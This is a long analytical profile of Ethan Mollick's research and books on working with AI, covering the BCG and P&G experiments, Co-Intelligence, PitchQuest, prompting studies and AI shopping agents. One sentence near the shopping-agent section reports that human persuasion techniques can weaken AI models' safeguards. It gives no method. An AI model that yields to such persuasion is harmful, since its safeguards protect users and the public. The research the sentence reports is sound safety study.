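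The researchers called this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier". A person who has just watched GPT-4 do well on one task will naturally trust it on a similar one, and nothing about the second task shows that GPT-4 might fail at it. The researchers picked the tasks, so the study doesn't measure how much of a consultant's job lies on each side of the frontier. The one task they tested beyond it shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is.

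Consultants with below-average baseline scores improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. Many people concluded that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers, and it probably did here. But the figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores, and those who first scored low through bad luck would tend to improve anyway.

The paper also describes two successful ways of working with AI. "Centaurs" divided the job between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, much like the co-editing students in Mollick's class.

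The study appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). By then GPT-4 was three years old and several generations behind. The percentages describe what one model did for consultants in 2023, so they are not a sound basis for estimating what current AI adds. The frontier has also moved a long way, as Mollick's crowdfunding test with Gemini 3 suggests. The study's general warning still applies, because people still can't tell from how hard a task looks whether AI will do it well. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and two of their co-authors have since studied teams rather than individuals in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), which they wrote with new co-authors including Lilach Mollick.

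### *Co-Intelligence*

Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence: Living and Working with AI* came out in April 2024. The title is his word for people and AI thinking and working together. Much of its advice comes down to four rules:

1. Always invite AI to the table.
2. Be the human in the loop.
3. Treat AI like a person, but tell it what kind of person it is.
4. Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use.

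The first rule follows from the jagged frontier. Mollick told TIME that nobody can say in advance what AI will be good at in a particular job, so people have to find out by trying it on everything they do. The second rule is needed because some of those attempts will fail, but it is also the rule that his own research gives the most reason to doubt. The BCG consultants were skilled humans in the loop, and the AI still led many of them to a wrong answer. Checking works when the person would have known the answer anyway or works it out separately, and then AI saves less time.

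The third rule is the most disputed. In practice it means treating a model like a coworker by giving it a role, examples and feedback. Mollick described this coworker to Byrne as "an infinitely patient new coworker" who forgets every conversation. The AI researchers Sasha Luccioni and Gary Marcus had already attacked this way of thinking in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People* (2023), warning that people who see a mind in a chatbot are easier to mislead and exploit.

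Mollick accepts that describing AI in human terms carries a danger. He told McKinsey to imagine "air quotes" around any human word he used for AI, and days before his book appeared he defended the habit in a post called *On the necessity of a sin*. He argues on practical grounds that managing a model like an employee gets most people most of the way to good results, while expecting it to behave like ordinary software, with the same output every time, misleads them.

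Mollick is probably right about how to write a prompt, but Luccioni and Marcus have the better case about trusting the answer. A colleague who does one analysis well will usually do a similar one well, but the BCG experiment showed that people can't assume this about AI.

The book ends with four scenarios instead of a forecast. AI might soon stop improving, improve steadily, improve exponentially, or match and then surpass human abilities. "Nobody actually knows the future of AI," Mollick wrote. The first scenario has not come true, though it looked plausible for a while. In August 2024 he observed that language models had "seemed a bit stuck at GPT-4 level since 2023", but by November 2025 he was writing that there had been no significant slowdown.

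*Co-Intelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller. According to Mollick's faculty page, *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* also chose it as a best book of the year. At least one college textbook, *Principles for Using AI in the Workplace and Classroom*, teaches the rules from *Co-Intelligence*.

### Views on AI risk

"I am a pragmatist," Mollick told Byrne in 2024, when asked to place himself between optimists and people who expect disaster. He expected AI's effects to be "good and bad and confusing" and thought they would be largest in highly creative jobs.

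Mollick takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In the McKinsey interview, at a time when some people were calling for a pause in AI development, he said that "we absolutely should be concerned" about a superintelligent AI and about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he complained that the subject "takes all the air out of the room". Work and education had changed dramatically in six months, and he saw far less effort going into understanding what that meant. He also thought AI was less likely to outsmart humanity than to level off or become perhaps ten times better.

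This is a reasonable complaint about public debate in 2023, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk of extinction deserves. An outcome can be less likely than the alternatives and still matter more, if it is bad enough and people have to prepare for it early. Mollick's stronger point is that a choice between stopping AI and continuing leaves out most of the decisions that managers and teachers face. A company whose analysts become much more productive can ask more of them, give them better work, or employ fewer of them. Mollick was alarmed by how many executives were waiting for someone else to decide.

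Mollick has discussed bias in detail as one of AI's near-term risks. He told TIME that research had found AI-written recommendation letters were more likely to describe women as warm and men as competent, and that he would never use AI to decide whom to hire. He was more comfortable using it to help with his own writing.

In 2023 Mollick advised the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group from outside the government that advises the US president on the work of the intelligence agencies.

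### Recognition in 2024

TIME named Mollick one of the 100 most influential people in AI on September 5, 2024, citing his focus on how people can use AI now, when so many discussions speculate about its future. On November 18, the business school news site Poets&Quants named him its MBA Professor of the Year. In the announcement, Byrne called him a master teacher but cited his pursuit of a disruptive technology and his "unparalleled mastery of the subject" as the reasons for the award. The award recognized his work explaining AI to the public at least as much as his MBA teaching.

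## Wharton Generative AI Labs and a second AI book, 2024 to 2026

For his first year and a half of writing about AI, Mollick mostly tested it alone and on his own work. In 2024, Wharton gave him a staff to help. On May 29, the Wharton School (2024) announced its AI & Analytics Initiative, with new funds for research and teaching and ChatGPT licenses for its MBA students. The school was also building a platform for quickly developing AI prototypes to improve how people work and learn. The announcement didn't mention Wharton Generative AI Labs, but according to Wharton Magazine, the Labs launched under the initiative. A paper from July 2024 carries the group's name, so the Labs very probably opened that summer.

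The Labs seem to have grown out of Wharton Interactive, the group that made Mollick's teaching games. In early 2024, a biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, still described him as leading that group. Mollick's faculty page lists PitchQuest, an AI simulation from 2023, as Wharton Interactive's work, but the paper about PitchQuest came from the Labs. Wharton doesn't appear to have explained how the two groups are formally related.

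Wharton's pages also give Mollick different titles. He and Lilach Mollick began as co-directors. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *About Us* now lists him as faculty director, Laura Zarrow as executive director, and Lilach Mollick as co-founder and senior fellow. His faculty page still listed him as co-director in August 2026, and so did Knowledge at Wharton's *Coexisting With AI at Work and Beyond* (2026) in November. Faculty director is almost certainly correct, because the Labs' page lists a new role for everyone involved and the other pages only repeat his old one.

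The Labs' largest gift as of December 2024 was $5 million from Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, according to the Wharton School's *Mark J. Pincus Pledges Visionary Gift to Elevate Generative AI Applications* (2024). It pays for a lab within the Labs that studies how companies could organize themselves around AI. That lab's main project is The Board, an AI system that advises entrepreneurs and managers, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *The Pincus AI Lab for Organizational Innovation*.

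### PitchQuest

PitchQuest lets a student practice pitching alone, with AI playing the other people, whereas students in The Startup Game pitched to a room full of classmates. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) calls these AI characters agents, although each is just a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions. The term "AI agent" now usually means a system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, while the agents in PitchQuest mainly talk and read transcripts.

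A session goes like this:

1. The student fills in a survey, which asks about hobbies, and watches a video lecture on pitching.
2. A mentor agent answers questions and may use the hobby in an example. Its instructions forbid it to write the pitch. After three questions it sends the student off to practice.
3. The student picks one of three investor characters and pitches either a ready-made company or an original idea. The investor agent asks about whatever is missing, such as the target audience.
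4. An evaluator agent reads the transcript and writes feedback. It also chooses which of two videos by a human expert the student sees, one for people who did well and one for people who need more practice.
5. Two further agents report to the teacher. The first reduces each transcript to one strength and one weakness, and the second turns these into a report on the class.

With each reply, the investor agent also writes notes, hidden from the student, that grade the pitch so far, list what is missing and plan the next question. These notes help it stay on track. In the paper's example, a student pitches an app full of virtual pet dragons. The investor calls the idea fascinating and asks who it is for, while the hidden notes give the pitch a C. After nine messages from the student, the software prompts the model to start wrapping up.

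The team was testing the agents one by one, for instance by running them repeatedly, arguing with them and trying to provoke harmful or biased answers. GPT-4 played pitches and negotiations well but had trouble with conflict and ethical dilemmas. The paper doesn't show that students became better at pitching. An evaluation of the teaching was still under way, and the team called for comparisons between AI simulations and other methods. The simulated investors were deliberately friendly to suit beginners, so a student who impresses one may still struggle with a real investor.

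Wharton Generative AI Labs has since released Primer, a free prototype that lets teachers make their own simulations. A teacher talks to Primer about a lesson, and it turns the conversation into a simulation that students can play. The team's earlier simulations often took months or years to build. The missing evidence on learning matters more now, because teachers can make simulations much faster than anyone can evaluate them.

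### Prompting advice and shopping agents

Mollick and others who write about AI give a lot of advice on how to word a request. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of it on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, using 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 100 times with each of four prompts, or about 158,000 times in total. Most tests of this kind use each question only once.

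The baseline prompt told the model how to format its answer. The second left that instruction out, the third began with "Please", and the fourth began with "I order you". The researchers then counted how many questions the model passed by three different standards. These are the approximate results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Right all 100 times | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
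| With formatting instruction | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Without it | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| "Please" | 23% | 31% | 45% |
| "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |

Politeness made no significant difference to GPT-4o's accuracy overall, but it could have a large effect on individual questions. Adding "please" raised the share of correct answers by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, and nobody could have predicted which questions it would help or hurt.

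Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is "consistently important", but their figures support a narrower claim. The instruction made the models more likely to give the right answer every time, but it had no benefit for either model by the majority standard.

They also report that neither model significantly beat random guessing when it had to be right all 100 times. This makes the models sound worse than they were. The comparison assumes that a guesser would score 25%, which is true only of someone who picks an answer once and repeats it 100 times. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get all 100 right. The finding about consistency still holds, since GPT-4o usually answered 47% of the questions correctly but reliably answered only 30%. Both models were already behind the best ones in March 2025, so the scores are now out of date.

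In later reports from 2025, the same team tested threats, offers of tips and expert personas, and found that none of them reliably made models more accurate. The persona result qualifies one of the rules in *Co-Intelligence*, that people should tell AI what kind of person it is. A persona may change how a model writes, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

In 2026 Wharton Generative AI Labs turned from how AI answers questions to how it shops for users. The Labs' *Research and Insights* summarizes roughly 26,000 tests of AI shopping agents. Shown only a product page, the agents made consistent recommendations. Adding a screenshot of one review, competing sources, or a "memory" about the user changed what they bought, as did changing the order of the sources or the way the agents looked up recommendations. Models reacted differently, but their choices became harder to predict as they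 were given more context.

Some of this is reasonable, since a bad review or a fact about the buyer should sometimes change a shopper's decision, but the order of the sources shouldn't. The finding is bad news for anyone who hopes to sell advice on marketing to AI agents, and Mollick has said that he can't tell companies how to influence them.

Another study from the Labs found that persuasion techniques that work on people can also weaken the safeguards of AI models.

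### Working in teams at Procter & Gamble

Mollick again joined a large experiment inside a company to gather evidence about ordinary office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* first came out as a working paper in March 2025. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua was the first author, as in the BCG study, followed by Charles Ayoubi, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Raffaella Sadun. Ethan and Lilach Mollick were among the other authors.

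The participants were 776 professionals from the research and development and commercial sides of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. They spent a day in an online workshop developing product ideas for their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with someone from the other side, and with or without GPT-4.

Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on proposal quality. People working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. People with AI also finished faster, by about 16% when working alone and 13% in pairs, and reported more positive emotions.

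Working with a colleague helped people a good deal when they didn't have AI, but hardly at all, on average, when they did. Companies still have a reason not to rush to break up their teams, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top 10%, and a company looking for new products cares more about its few best ideas than about the average one.

AI also blurred the line between specialists. Without it, people from research and development proposed technical ideas and commercial people proposed commercial ones, but both groups produced a balanced mix when they used AI. The Labs saw something similar in 20 interviews at game studios, where AI helped most once people used it to do jobs close to their own. The biggest gains came from studios that had planned around AI from the start and used small teams of generalists. However, new studios have the advantage of no old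 habits to undo, and the gains were described in interviews rather than measured.

The experiment lasted one day and used newly formed pairs. A team that has worked together for years may have more to offer than two near-strangers on a video call. The proposals written with AI were also much longer, which may have impressed the judges, and nobody tested whether the products would sell. AI replaced a teammate in the sense that it improved a first proposal, but most of what colleagues do for one another comes after that stage.

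### Vibefounding

Mollick has also applied these ideas to startups, his oldest subject, in Vibefounding, a Wharton course in which students create companies with AI. According to his faculty page, the first sessions cover prompting and working with agents from several AI providers. From the fourth session, students use AI to speed up finding an idea, talking to customers, building a prototype and planning the business.

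His published results so far are informal. In *Management as AI Superpower*, a newsletter post from January 2026, he described an experimental class that gave students, mostly from the executive MBA program, four days to create a startup. Few had ever written code. He estimated that they got about ten times as far as students did in a whole semester before AI.

Mollick has taught entrepreneurship long enough to make that comparison, and a working prototype is hard to fake. But the executive students had years of experience in their industries, which the regular MBA students in earlier classes mostly lacked. The class is also weak evidence of whether the companies will survive, since building a product in a day with AI doesn't make customers decide any faster whether they want it.

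### *Co-Existence*

By 2026 Mollick thought the period his first AI book described was ending. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that *Co-Intelligence* wasn't exactly out of date, but described a time when people worked by going back and forth with chatbots. His second AI book, *Co-Existence: The Next Phase of AI*, came out on October 20. On its website, Mollick (2026) calls it a book about living with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you". The website also has a page for AI agents.

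The main change is from exchanging prompts with AI to handing work over to it. The new book adds the conjurer to the centaurs and cyborgs of the BCG study. A conjurer summons agents, gives them a task and judges what comes back. Mollick (2026) explains in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, "You can only be in so many loops at once." He made that post's charts this way, with a couple of sentences of instructions and many requests to "make it better". The AI also corrected his count of the months between the two books.

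He bases his case for the change on how much work AI can now do unaided. He cites METR, a research group that measured AI by how long the tasks it could complete would take a person. The limit on task length rose from about four minutes with GPT-4 to 17 hours in April 2026, when he turned in his draft. METR then said its methods could no longer measure the limit accurately.

The 17 hours come from a METR measure that only required the AI to succeed half the time. Someone who delegates a two-day job at that limit should expect about half of the attempts to fail, and has to notice which ones did. Mollick does say that conjuring carries new risks, because people lose control over what the AI is doing to get its results.

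Most of his 2024 advice has survived, with one large exception:

| Rule in *Co-Intelligence* | Mollick's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always invite AI to the table | People still have to find out for themselves what AI does well in their jobs |
| Be the human in the loop | People can't check every step, so they should delegate, judge the results and keep the important choices |
| Treat AI like a person | Still useful, but it can make people too comfortable with a system they don't understand |
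| Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use | Still true |

The BCG experiment had already cast doubt on the second rule, and a conjurer has to judge more work than those consultants did while seeing less of it being done. Mollick answers, in an interview on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*, that this is a great time to be an expert because experts can tell whether the result is any good.

Mollick thinks AI has already broken the way people become experts. For thousands of years, he argues, junior people learned by doing the work their bosses didn't want to do. Now junior employees get better results by using AI, and their managers would also rather have AI do the work. He thinks companies will have to teach deliberately what people used to learn on the job. "Adding friction at the right points might be really important," he says, and he suggests time without AI, presentations at which colleagues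 ask hard questions, and perhaps formal tests.

This is probably the most useful part of his recent thinking and the hardest to put into practice. A school can make an exam without AI count for 80% of the grade, but a company that spends money on training juniors the slow way may lose them to a competitor that didn't. Companies therefore have little incentive to do it, even when everyone agrees that someone should.

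Mollick wants people to keep some role in work done by AI. He describes StrongDM, a security software company where no human may write or even look at the code, and calls this "the wrong way to go, ultimately". He thinks people make different and more interesting decisions, and he doesn't want Claude's judgment on everything. In an earlier study that gives this some support, Mollick, Lennart Meincke and Christian Terwiesch found that GPT-4's product ideas were less varied than those of groups of people, although better prompts closed most of the gap.

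He now seems less inclined to expect AI to level off than he was in 2023. On *Strange Loop* he said that exponential growth had not slowed much and that the AI companies saw no barrier ahead. When asked about self-improving AI, he said that nobody knows what such a world would look like, but that AI's remaining weak spots might make the change less dramatic than people expect.

The best-documented early response to the book is favorable. Arnold (2026), in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, calls it "a brilliant text", though she says she isn't writing a review. She sorted her own uses of AI into his categories and found some work she would never hand over. She gives her weekly pile of circulars straight to AI, but when she studies interviews or similar material, she reads everything and does the first round of analysis herself, and only then might let AI help refine it.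 Doing this work first is a better rule than simply checking the output, because she knows the material before she has to judge what AI did with it.

No full critical review appears to have come out yet. Penguin Random House, the publisher, quotes a reader who calls the book a "masterpiece", but publishers print only favorable endorsements.

### Positions and company ties in December 2026

Mollick remains an associate professor of management at Wharton and is faculty director of the Labs. He also holds two honorary titles at the school, Ralph J. Roberts Distinguished Faculty Scholar and Rowan Fellow. He still writes One Useful Thing and, according to his faculty page, advises "numerous organizations", which the page does not name.

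His work also connects him to AI companies. According to Fortune, he and Lilach Mollick teach a course on using ChatGPT that OpenAI and Wharton offer together for educators. Wharton's 2024 agreement to provide ChatGPT to MBA students was OpenAI's first such collaboration with a business school. The Labs' senior fellows include Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google AI Studio and previously worked at OpenAI, and Sherry Lachman, OpenAI's former head of social impact. Mollick says he spends his time talking to AI labs.

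None of this shows that an AI company pays him personally, and someone who explains new models to the public has good reasons to know the people who build them. These ties matter more in judging his opinions about products and the pace of progress than in judging his experiments, because other researchers can check the experiments' design and numbers.
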